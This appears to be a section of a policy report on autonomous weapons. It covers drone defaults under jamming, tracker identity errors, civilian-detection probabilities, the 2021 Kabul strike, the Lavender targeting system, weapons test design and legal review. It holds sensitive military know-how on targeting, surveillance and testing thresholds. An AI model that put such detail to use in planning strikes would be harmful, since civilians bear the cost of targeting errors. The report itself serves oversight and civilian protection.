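The main objection to cautious defaults is that an enemy who knows a drone goes home when it loses contact can defeat it with a jammer alone. The war in Ukraine has made this objection hard to dismiss, because a drone that turned back there at the first interruption would often fail to reach its target.

A cautious default can still let the system carry out decisions that people have already made. Under the 2012 American rule, a disconnected drone could not choose new targets but could still attack the one its operator had selected, so jamming would not stop that attack. This works well against a bridge or a parked aircraft but badly against vehicles that move out of sight, as in the radar example. Armies most want autonomy for attacking such vehicles.

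Forces can also make the link harder to break. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them, and radio jamming can't affect the signal inside it. The fibre limits range and can snag or snap, and a swarm of long-range drones can't use it. Such swarms will sometimes lose contact, so it still matters what they do by default when that happens.

An enemy can also exploit a permissive default. If a drone starts selecting its own targets when it loses its link, the enemy can jam the link to trigger that change at a chosen place and time, for example beside decoys or on a road full of refugees. The drone would then be acting with the least information where the enemy wants it to make a mistake. Keeping the drone's behaviour secret helps only a little. A force can vary waiting times and routes home, but its own air defences must know those routes, and an enemy who captures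 enough drones will learn the pattern.

Missed attacks still matter, and if jamming defeats one mission after another, commanders may reasonably give more weight to each target that escapes and accept a lower firing threshold. They should make that decision openly and before launch, within the law's limits on doubt, instead of having a timer change the weapon's mode when the signal drops.

The objection is strongest for defensive weapons, because a ship's gun that locks when its network fails leaves the crew unprotected. It is usually better to keep someone on board who can supervise the gun without a radio link, as the 2012 exemption assumed. If an enemy disables an uncrewed weapon searching for targets far from friendly troops, the commander loses a mission and perhaps a drone. The commander can plan for that loss by sending more drones or a different weapon, but cannot undo a strike on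 the wrong vehicle.

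## Surveillance systems that track and flag without an operator

A drone that has lost contact with its operator and locked its weapons can still watch the ground, and its recordings may later help someone choose a target. Its software alone has to decide where to point the sensors, which tracks to join, whom or what to flag, and what to keep or pass on.

### What the software decides

A camera that covers a large area shows little detail. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) uses footage from an airborne system whose six cameras together covered about 35 km². They took 1.25 frames a second, and each vehicle filled less than 10 by 10 pixels. To identify anything, a system has to point a narrower camera at part of the area and neglect the rest. If it always picks places that already look suspicious, it will find more suspicious activity there, partly because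 it spends more time looking.

The images in that footage measure 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, and the camera produces 150 million pixels a second. A weak radio link can't carry that much, so a drone would have to send a summary, such as a list of tracks with a few small pictures, and might overwrite the rest. An analyst who doubts the summary can check it only against the images the software kept.

Joining tracks across a gap requires re-identification, which *VisDrone-ReID* (2026) defines as associating a specific object across different times, places or cameras. To decide what to flag, the system compares the joined track with a pattern, such as a car stopping at a suspected house, so a mistake in joining tracks carries over into the flag.

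### How a track loses its person

*Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026) describes a simple rule for joining track fragments. The software extends the earlier fragment at its last speed, joins it to a later fragment that begins soon enough and close enough to the extended end, and gives the whole chain one identity. This rule tests whether the same object could have reached that spot, but on a busy street several other objects could have reached it too.

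Suppose the software always joins a track to somebody after a gap and picks the right person 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the track still follows the original person after ten gaps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Correct at each gap | After 5 gaps | After 10 gaps | After 20 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
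| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

After a wrong join, the software may follow the wrong person without further error, so high confidence at the latest gap is no evidence that the earlier joins were right. In practice, errors also cluster in difficult places. If half the tracks cross open country, where 99% of joins are right, and half cross a market, where 91% are, the average is still 95%. After ten gaps, 90% of the tracks in open country would be intact, but only 39% of those in the market.

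Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, tested seven trackers that help robots move among pedestrians, using the same detections for all of them. After gaps of about 1.5 seconds, the best tracker gave the pedestrian the same identity as before in 69.8% of cases. Three others did so in between 42% and 56% of cases, and the remaining three in less than 5%. The trackers' overall scores ranged only from 24% to 30%, so they barely reflected this difference. Failures included assigning a new identity or producing no output, so these figures don't show how often a tracker confused one person with another.

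Trackers have similar trouble with drone footage of traffic. Chou, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking*, compared six trackers on 20 test videos and counted between 139 and 941 identity switches per tracker. In two other videos, the tracker with the fewest switches changed the identities of four of the six vehicles that passed under a bridge. Six vehicles are a tiny sample, but a tracker with a low total can evidently still fail at difficult moments. The researchers' own tracker kept all six identities. However, it deletes a track after 30 missed frames, and it gave a new number to a vehicle that was hidden for 50 frames.

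Giving a previously seen vehicle a new number is usually a safer mistake than matching it to the wrong vehicle, because the system only loses the vehicle's history instead of giving it another vehicle's. Chou and colleagues designed their matching rule accordingly, accepting some missed matches to avoid wrong ones between similar neighbouring vehicles.

### "No civilians seen"

People may be present even when a surveillance system detects none, as with the drone over a tree canopy. Many trackers find vehicles in wide-area footage by comparing successive frames. *Exploring Local Context for Multi-target Tracking in Wide Area Aerial Surveillance* (2016) points out that vehicles that stop or slow down then go undetected for long periods. Such a tracker can therefore register a road as empty when a bus is parked on it.

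A short calculation gives the chance that an empty result is wrong. Let *q* be the chance, before looking, that a civilian is present, and *d* the chance of detecting that civilian in any one minute. If the minutes are independent and the system never detects people who aren't there, the chance that a civilian is present after *t* minutes with no detection is

*q*(1 − *d*)ᵗ / [*q*(1 − *d*)ᵗ + 1 − *q*]

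The table gives the viewing time needed to bring that chance down to 1%.

| Chance before looking | Total detection probability needed | Minutes if *d* is 5% | Minutes if *d* is 20% | Minutes if *d* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 47 | 11 | 4 |
| 50% | 99% | 90 | 21 | 7 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 133 | 31 | 10 |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that civilians are in a family courtyard in the late afternoon, and that a surveillance system has a 20% chance each minute of detecting them if they are there. In two minutes, it would have only a 36% chance of detecting civilians who are present. If it sees nobody in that time, the chance that civilians are present is still 85%.

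Even these times are too short if people stay indoors. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a family is in the building, and one family in ten would stay out of view the whole time. Watching from above, for however long, cannot bring that chance below about 9%. The system then needs another kind of information, such as a record of who lives there, or it has to treat the building as occupied.

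The difference between seeing no civilians and knowing that none are present is easily lost in a report. Before an American strike at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, allied Syrian forces reported the area clear of civilians, while the nearest American special forces reported that they could observe none. Just Security quotes both phrases in its annotated copy of the military's statement, but only the second describes what anyone had seen. The strike killed civilians, but the number is disputed.

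Detection also depends on how carefully someone examines the images. According to a redacted American inquiry into another strike, published by The Intercept, analysts discovered that a supposed man was a woman with a child only after the attack, when they watched the video repeatedly. The inquiry found that time was the biggest factor, because the original team had felt pressure to be quick.

### How an inference becomes an observation

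Some software deliberately inserts guesses into its data. The tracker in *Tracking Road Users using Constraint Programming* (2020) fills short gaps by adding "new detections" at positions between the real ones. According to the paper, a long gap probably hides a change of identity, so filling it would add false detections. For traffic counts, filling short gaps is reasonable as long as the software marks the added points.

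Suppose a drone loses a suspect behind a market and joins his track to that of a man who enters a house, with a 70% chance that they are the same person. The tracker passes on only the track number, and a mapping program records that the suspect entered the house. Another program looks for links between people and lists the owner as an associate. Each program works as designed but leaves out how uncertain its result is, so an analyst reads only that a drone followed a suspect to an associate's home. If there was an 80% chance that the first man was rightly a suspect and a 50% chance that anyone he visited was an associate, the whole account has only a 28% chance of being true, assuming the three probabilities are independent.

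### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

Humans made the decision in the best-documented military case of these errors. On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, including seven children.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Intelligence pointed to another attack involving a white Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a suspected Islamic State compound when Ahmadi's car stopped there at 8:52 a.m. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, gave this timeline at a briefing transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). Analysts then followed the car for eight hours.

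In the Kabul drone strike that killed 10 civilians, the US military picked the wrong car at the start, rather than confusing it with another while tracking it. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, concluded that the likely failure was in linking the intelligence to a particular house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. The match was weak evidence because the car was a Corolla, the most common vehicle in Afghanistan, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes.

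Accounts of the house differ. McKenzie said that militants fired rockets from the compound the next day. The New York Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, found that the house was most likely the home of Ahmadi's boss, and a senior official said the real safe house might have been next door. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that the military's own inquiry, obtained in part, placed the rocket attack about 200 metres from the compound. Journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota, so the warning may have correctly described a different car.

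Once analysts suspected Ahmadi, they interpreted ordinary events as evidence against him.

| What the analysts saw | What they inferred | The later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone handed over a bag. | It resembled the computer bag used in the airport bombing. | It held his boss's laptop. |
| Men carefully loaded containers. | The containers held explosives. | They probably held water. |
| The car made many stops. | The driver was evading surveillance. | He was running errands and driving colleagues. |
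| A man met the car in the courtyard. | He was an accomplice. | He was Ahmadi's cousin. |
| A large fireball followed the strike. | The car had carried explosives. | A propane or gas tank had probably ignited. |

The car reached its last stop at 4:51 p.m. and the missile struck at 4:53. Operators had scanned the courtyard and seen only Ahmadi and one other man. Said found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch. According to Just Security, he also found that two children were visible nine seconds before it, though he considered them easy to miss. CIA analysts had reportedly seen children too, but their warning did not reach the strike team in time.

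One witness told the military inquiry that new intelligence had by then moved the expected time of the attack to the next day. The team fired anyway because it feared losing the car and because the courtyard walls would limit the blast. Later that day Central Command said it had "no indications" of civilian deaths, although analysts had reported possible casualties within 20 minutes of the strike.

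Said found no violation of the law. He recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a better check for civilians, but only for urgent defensive strikes in cities. Just Security doubts that the faults were limited to those strikes, since other drone strikes rely on the same methods of interpreting behaviour. That criticism is persuasive, because a common car and a carried bag are no stronger evidence when analysts have more time.

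### Marking what is inferred

The remedy for predicted positions, a label with an age and an error estimate, works for other inferences too. For a courtyard like the one in Kabul, using the invented 20% detection rate, the records might look like this:

| Item | Unmarked record | Marked record |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 0 | Unknown; none detected in 2 minutes, with a 36% chance of detecting anyone present |
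| Cargo | Explosives | Containers observed; contents inferred |
| Link to the suspected house | Confirmed | Inferred from one stop, 8 hours ago |

Every program that handles these records also needs a separate value for "unknown", because a database that accepts only numbers may turn an empty field into zero.

Trackers can also leave identity unknown. The system in *Identity-Consistent Analysis of Long-Shot Windsurfing Video* (2026) first rules out joining track fragments whose motion fits too poorly or whose outline changes more than threefold in area or shape, so it can leave fragments separate instead of choosing the least bad match. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados suggest separating two functions that many trackers combine, so that a tracker can stop publishing a position it can no longer support but keep the identity in memory in case the person reappears.

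These remedies have drawbacks. A cautious tracker produces many short tracks, and analysts who see "unknown" everywhere may start to ignore it, as officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. The labels should therefore restrict how the data can be used. For example, until a person has checked the original images, a targeting program could refuse any entry whose link to a suspect is only inferred. In Kabul, people checked the images but already believed the car was a threat, so the reviewer should be someone whose job is to look for an innocent explanation.

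### Flagging a whole population

Automated flagging can apply the same sort of inference to far more people than analysts could follow. Fortune (2024) relayed accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely they resembled known militants. Its training data included some civil defence workers. At one point its list reportedly had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said few of them received much human review, although the system was known to be only 90% accurate. If that means nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not. The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack.

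In an Associated Press investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer said the military's targeting system had misidentified high school students as potential fighters. The only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, an exam list with at least 1,000 names. The officer caught the mistake. Software also transcribes and translates intercepted calls and messages, which the military can then cross-check with its targeting systems, so a mistranslation could enter those systems as if the person had said it. These accounts are useful evidence of how flagging can go wrong, but they rest on unnamed sources and can't establish how often it does.

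### Privacy and the case for watching more

Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects to the data collection whether or not an attack follows. Systems that identify people need information on whole populations, from phones, social media and biometric records, and they infer more than people disclosed. The European Union's AI Act excludes military uses, and data protection laws often exempt national security. Privacy International warns that military surveillance tools tend to move into policing and border control, and that constant surveillance restricts freedom of movement, expression and assembly. It wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that includes privacy safeguards.

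The military case for wider surveillance is that it can save civilians. McKenzie argued that future strikes in Afghanistan would allow time to watch a target with several aircraft and learn its "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes and when. The viewing-time table supports him on detecting civilians, since hours of watching can find people whom two minutes would miss. The CIA's reported sighting also suggests that another camera can help if its warning arrives in time.

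Privacy International replies that more data does not mean more accuracy, because poor or biased data can produce more false targets. The Kabul strike supports this. Eight hours of surveillance did not correct the team's initial misidentification and only made the team more confident. More surveillance therefore protects civilians only if people use it to look for evidence against an attack as well as for it.

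The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection programme from just under 200 people to around two dozen before the war with Iran, according to Defense One (2026). The DoW Inspector General (2026) recommended a plan to comply with federal law on civilian protection, but the department's policy chief did not agree that one was needed.

Privacy and civilian protection can also conflict over how long to keep recordings. Deleting them quickly protects the people filmed, but Said could find the child in the courtyard only because the footage still existed. A system could delete most footage on a fixed schedule and seal the recordings that led to any flag or strike, so that investigators can open them but the software can't search them for new suspects.

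## Testing behaviour with missing and false data

A rule that locks a drone's weapons when a track expires protects nobody if the software fails to apply it under jamming. Testers can check whether the software applies the rule by removing or corrupting the drone's data and recording what the drone does. They first have to decide which faults to introduce, what behaviour counts as correct and how many trials to run.

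### From a list of data to a test plan

Testers first list every decision the system makes on its own and the information each decision needs. They then plan trials in which each piece of information is missing, late, degraded or false. The table applies this to the armed drone in the earlier example, which may attack only the radar vehicle its operator selected.

| Information needed | Example of a fault | Required behaviour |
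|---|---|---|
| Unbroken track of the selected vehicle | Hide the vehicle for 30 seconds | Lock all weapons when the prediction expires at 24 seconds |
| Operator's orders | Deliver an order 19 minutes late | Ignore it and wait for a new selection |
| Camera image | Add fog or blur | Hold, or look again from another position |
| Own position | Shift the satellite position by 900 m | Assume the larger error and shrink the permitted area |
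| Time | Stop the clock | Treat the permission as expired |
| No-strike list | Load a copy that is past its age limit | Hold |

Testing four faults on each of six items gives 24 single-fault trials per scene. Testers also combine faults, starting with those that share a cause. For example, jamming can block both the operator's link and the satellite position, and a drone that can handle losing either one may fail when it loses both. Testers repeat each trial with a real target and with a civilian vehicle, and run the same scene without a fault for comparison.

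Testers need an exact, written description of the required behaviour before the first trial. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. In its example, engineers specify that a robot arm must not touch objects and must also grasp a tool. A rule that a weapon "must not use old data" is untestable unless it gives an age limit for each item of data.

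Whether the drone passes a trial depends on the information it had. It fails if it loses track of the vehicle for 30 seconds and then attacks, even if it hits the vehicle the operator chose. It passes if it holds fire on a real target because fog hid the details.

Testers record whether the system acted, held or sought more information, how long it took and what led to the decision. The guidebook recommends building tools into the software to record sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the path to each decision. Without such tools, testers might mistake a crash in a drone's camera program for a cautious decision to hold. Seeking more information also needs a time limit, so that a drone that circles indefinitely fails the test.

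A list of data will not reveal every dangerous case. The guidebook also describes system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts take each command and work out what happens if it is missing, unwanted, badly timed, or lasts too long or too short a time. One team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft, flown by a neural network, that had already gone through the mandatory safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and software, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. This is only one case, but it suggests that the mandatory checks can miss many safety-critical issues.

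### Acting wrongly and holding wrongly

An accuracy score counts attacking when the weapon should hold fire and holding fire when it should attack as equal errors, although their consequences are very different. Suppose two weapons each go through 1,000 trials, in which they should attack in 500 and hold fire in the other 500.

| Result | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Acted when it should have held (500 trials) | 2 | 48 |
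| Held when it should have acted (500 trials) | 48 | 2 |
| Overall score | 95% | 95% |

Weapon B strikes wrongly 24 times as often as weapon A. If one wrongful strike is as bad as 99 missed targets, weapon A's errors are together as bad as 246 missed targets and weapon B's as bad as 4,754. For a ship's gun facing missiles, the same results could make B the better weapon.

Reviewers should see both counts for each fault as well as for the whole test. A weapon that holds correctly in fog but attacks whenever its clock stops can still have a good average across the whole test. The same counts work for a surveillance system, where acting means reporting a firm identification.

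### How many clean trials are enough

Wrongful strikes ought to be rare, so a short test will often show none even if the weapon is too dangerous to use. If the weapon errs with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Each error that testers find raises the number of trials needed.

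| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |

A weapon has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true error rate is one in 3,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. Fixing a fault creates a new program, so the count must restart at zero, though developers will be tempted to carry on counting. Repeating the test without a fix is worse, because a weapon with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Developers should therefore have to disclose every attempt.

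Even 3,000 trials can miss an error that matters in a large war. In Iraq, the Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft in 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a test with 3,000 friendly aircraft would have had about a 14% chance of showing at least one error.

### Independent and representative trials

The 3/*n* limit holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions the system will meet. Suppose testers photograph 100 vehicles from 30 positions each and count this as 3,000 trials. If the weapon identifies a given vehicle either correctly in every photograph or wrongly in every photograph, the 30 photographs of that vehicle amount to one trial. If there are no errors, the test then supports an error rate below 3%, rather than the 0.1% the testers calculated. Testing with new vehicles, places and days adds more evidence than taking extra pictures of the same vehicles.

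The conditions in which trials are run matter as much as the number of trials. Suppose all 3,000 trials take place in clear weather, but 5% of the vehicles the drone will meet are in fog. If it errs on 10% of those, its overall error rate is at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit. Running 5% of the trials in fog would give 150 foggy trials, which could show at best that the error rate in fog is below 2%. Testers who need a tighter limit for fog must run more foggy trials, then weight the results by how common fog is when they estimate the overall error rate.

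Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, jamming and an expired map, give 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination 3,000 times would take about 3.1 million flights. At 20 minutes per flight, one drone would have to fly nonstop for 117 years. According to the guidebook, a real autonomous system may meet billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios, so testers have to choose which ones to test.

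Testers could start with one case with no faults, then test each of the ten faults alone and in every pair, which makes 56 cases. Six cases would be enough to cover every pair in all four states (both faults present, both absent, only the first present, or only the second), but five of those six would have six faults present at once. A drone that locks its weapons at the first fault could pass all five without showing how it handles any of the other faults.

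Testers can then use software to search for unusual results and for the points at which behaviour changes. This is a good way to find failures, but the search targets difficult cases, so testers need a separate random sample to estimate the error rate.

### Simulation, test ranges and operations

A simulator can run far more trials than any test range and can include events too dangerous to stage. The guidebook nevertheless warns against using simulation to replace live testing rather than supplement it. Simulated sensors may lack the noise and delays of real ones, and some autonomous software behaves realistically only at normal speed, which removes much of the advantage in the number of trials.

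Cummings, who studied crashes of self-driving cars, argues that testers who use only simulation may never find hidden failures. The cars' designers had anticipated missed detections and planning errors, but Cummings says the more common problems, possible false detections and unexpected actions by other road users, emerged only on real roads. She wants governments to build physical ranges for testing AI and to share the cost with companies.

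Her evidence supports field experience more strongly than testing on ranges. The surprises came on public roads, whereas on a range someone usually decides beforehand who will drive where. She also notes that researchers had long known about false detections, so what they learned from public roads may mainly have been how often these happen and how other drivers respond.

No range can fully reproduce combat, either. A range has no real enemy or fleeing civilians, and safety rules limit what testers can do with jammers and explosives. The guidebook acknowledges that some enemy actions are hard to represent. But a range can reveal many faults that occur without an enemy, such as those caused by glare from a low sun, dust on a lens or an underwater communications system that interferes with a vehicle's own sonar. A simulator would show these faults only if somebody had thought to model their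 causes.

Range trials also show whether the simulator is accurate. Suppose it predicts one error per 1,000 trials in dust, but 200 real trials produce four. If the prediction were correct, fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 200 trials would produce four or more errors. The testers should therefore discard the simulated results for dust, however many error-free runs they include.

Operations test a weapon against the real enemy and the real mix of vehicles, but errors there can kill people, and many go unnoticed. When a weapon holds fire, its users may never learn whether the object was a target. After a strike behind enemy lines, they may be unable to inspect the wreck. Armed forces can avoid some of the danger by first flying the software on an unarmed drone, recording what it would have attacked, and then checking those decisions against better information.

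The guidebook would accept weaker evidence for certifying a system that has a validated runtime monitor, a simple program that can override a complex controller. This is reasonable for limits on area and time, but not for target identification, which still needs the full number of trials because a simple monitor can't check it.

### US guidance and the staff who apply it

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. In December 2024, the Department of Defense (2024) issued a manual setting procedures for operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, in which testers judge how a system performs under realistic conditions of use. Two guidebooks followed in 2025 on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental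 Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February, and the volume on autonomous systems in September. The September guidebook is non-binding and offers no guarantee that its methods will succeed.

While publishing this advice, the Pentagon shrank the office that independently oversees operational tests. Hegseth ordered the reorganisation in May 2025, citing redundant and non-essential work and predicting savings of $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. The audit's breakdown by area adds up to only 89 posts in May 2025,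 so the exact size of the cut is unclear.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had ended or merged. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. Tests of new autonomous weapons bought this way may therefore get no independent oversight.

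GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. According to Breaking Defense, it also left gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare. That gap is especially serious for autonomous weapons because electronic warfare specialists know how jamming and false signals affect a system's data. These warnings are about the office's capacity and are not evidence that a faulty weapon has reached troops.

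Outsiders now find testing harder to check. A letter from two Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), says that by 31 July 2026 the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. The department called this a security measure. POGO, a watchdog group, found in August that the files were still online but not linked, and published its own links. The letter also says that the department had acted on none of the 13 recommendations on testing policy that GAO made in December 2025.

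NATO has agreed principles that closely resemble the American ones. In its 2021 AI strategy, members committed to testing the safety, security and robustness of each system within well-defined uses and throughout its life. In a 2024 revision, NATO called for an alliance-wide testing network, including centres affiliated with DIANA, its innovation programme. These commitments leave much of the detail to member states. Cummings urges NATO, the United Nations and interested countries to replace general guidelines with specific test protocols and shared facilities, partly to make up for the American cuts. A shared list of faults and required behaviours would be a practical start, because states could use it without revealing how their weapons work.

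### Retesting after a software update

A test result applies to the software version tested. After a weapon's first operational test, the Department of Defense directive requires testing every further change to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states (modes such as tracking, loitering or returning). A new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the possible switches between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The work grows quickly with each added state, because ten states allow up to 90 switches and an eleventh adds up to 20 more.

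The directive also requires developers to demonstrate, before fielding, that they can reprogram a weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways. According to the guidebook, some systems are likely to receive updates weekly or even daily. But 3,000 flights of 20 minutes each take 1,000 hours, so testers can't repeat a full set of physical trials for every update.

After a software update, testers can replay recorded missions through the old and new versions and compare the decisions. If the versions disagree on 120 of 50,000 recorded cases, and in nine of those the new version attacks where the old one held fire, a person should examine those nine first. Updates that retrain a neural network should be tested on the widest range of recorded missions, because a correction for one type of vehicle can change how the network classifies others.

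In replay testing, a recording can't show what the camera would have seen if the new software had pointed it elsewhere, so changes to movement or sensor control need simulation or flight tests. Developers may also gradually tune their software to the stored cases, so testers should keep some cases that the developers never see.

### Signs of untested conditions

The guidebook calls for testing to continue after fielding, because many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear beforehand. The directive requires a monitoring regime to be in place before fielding, to detect changes in the environment, the data and how people use the weapon. Both testing and monitoring depend on logs, and Stumborg and colleagues recommend recording a system's inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes so that people can analyse them after an operation.

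| Sign in the logs | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The system flags more inputs as unfamiliar. | New terrain, weather or vehicle types |
| Sensors disagree more often or by larger amounts. | Jamming, false signals or a failing sensor |
| Link outages last longer than in any test. | Stronger jamming or greater distance |
| The share of objects that score above the firing threshold changes. | A new mix of vehicles or a fault in the classifier |
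| The system holds much more or much less often. | Poorer data, or a safeguard that no longer works |
| Two faults occur together that testers never combined. | A gap in the test plan |

Analysts need figures from the original tests to tell a real change from chance. Suppose the system flagged 2% of inputs as unfamiliar during testing, then flags 12 of 200 separate objects in its first week of service. That is 6%, and chance alone would produce 12 or more flags in fewer than one in 1,000 such weeks. Analysts who check many signs will still get some false alarms. If they check 20 unrelated signs every week, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, they will get at least one false alarm in about 18% of weeks.

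Commanders should agree on what each alarm will trigger before a campaign begins, because during it they would be under pressure to keep the weapon in use. For example, if sensor readings differ more than they ever did in tests, the weapon could lose its permission to attack until testers have repeated the relevant trials.

The most useful logs are the hardest to obtain. A munition that explodes on its target destroys its logs, and a jammed drone can't transmit its own. Analysts have to rely on logs from the drones that came back, which probably met the mildest conditions. They should treat missing logs as a possible sign of untested conditions and compare how many drones fail to return with how many they expected to lose.

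## Approving use, assigning responsibility and making rules

Test results show how often a weapon attacks wrongly when its data fail. People still have to decide whether the law permits the weapon, under what conditions an armed force may use it, and who is responsible for its mistakes. Governments disagree about how many of these questions a treaty should settle.

### Legal review before adoption

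Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States don't have to publish their reviews and few do, so outsiders can rarely tell what a reviewer asked.

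Reviewers of a rifle can leave the choice of targets to the soldier who will fire it, but an autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice. Its reviewers must therefore also ask whether the software lets users obey the rules on attack. Singapore's delegate reminded the UN expert group that lawyers judge a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use and don't demand perfect prediction, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Where jamming is routine, expected use includes losing the link to the operator, so a review that assumes a working link has not examined the weapon as soldiers will use it.

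These are some of the questions a reviewer can put to a developer about gaps:

| Question | Useful answer | Reason to restrict or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Which assumptions replace missing data? | A list with the source, likely error and expiry time of each | An assumption that permits an attack never expires. |
| Who set the firing threshold? | A named official, and how many missed targets that official would accept to avoid one wrongful strike | It is an engineer's default that no commander or lawyer approved. |
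| What mix of targets and civilian objects does the threshold presuppose? | A range, with the expected number of wrongful strikes across it | The planned area lies outside the range. |
| What happens if the link, position or clock fails? | A stored instruction for each, with test results | The weapon keeps its permission to attack. |
| Where and when must nobody use the weapon? | Limits that the software enforces | The limits appear only in a manual. |

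Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. For example, if a weapon completes 3,000 independent trials against civilian vehicles without a wrongful attack, that supports an error rate below 0.1%. It might then make up to one wrongful strike in 100 missions if it meets ten civilian vehicles on each mission, or up to one every two missions if it meets 500. A reviewer who accepts the first risk but not the second can bar the weapon from places where planners expect more than ten civilian vehicles.

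The expert group also discussed reviewing a weapon again after changes to its targeting functions. In another United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate argued that this matters more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind. Russia seems to have thought the provision unnecessary because an ordinary legal review already covers such changes. Pakistan has the better argument where software is updated weekly, since an update can alter how a weapon classifies buses without changing anything a lawyer would notice. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a field manual by UNIDIR with realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. The manual's questions on the law of war could help a reviewer think of cases that the developer left out.

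### The American approval process

The US directive requires policy approval as well as legal review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within set limits and makes failures less likely. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials examine test results, training and the final legal review. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior approval but not the legal review.

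The early approval is the better time to ask about gaps in a system's information, because engineers can still add a sensor or a second clock cheaply. But some supervised defensive weapons go through neither approval.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version apparently still applies.

Congress may put parts of the process into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would codify the existing review and set criteria for testing. It would also require:

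- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its first two requirements depend on an operator being able to reach the weapon. Read strictly, they would rule out a weapon built to work under jamming, though a looser reading would require only that supervision be possible while the link works. The last two requirements would help more when the link is down. A record of near misses could reveal a dangerous assumption before it leads to a death, rather than in an inquiry afterward. The draft assigns performance checks to the operational testing office, whose proposed budget the Pentagon has cut by two-thirds.

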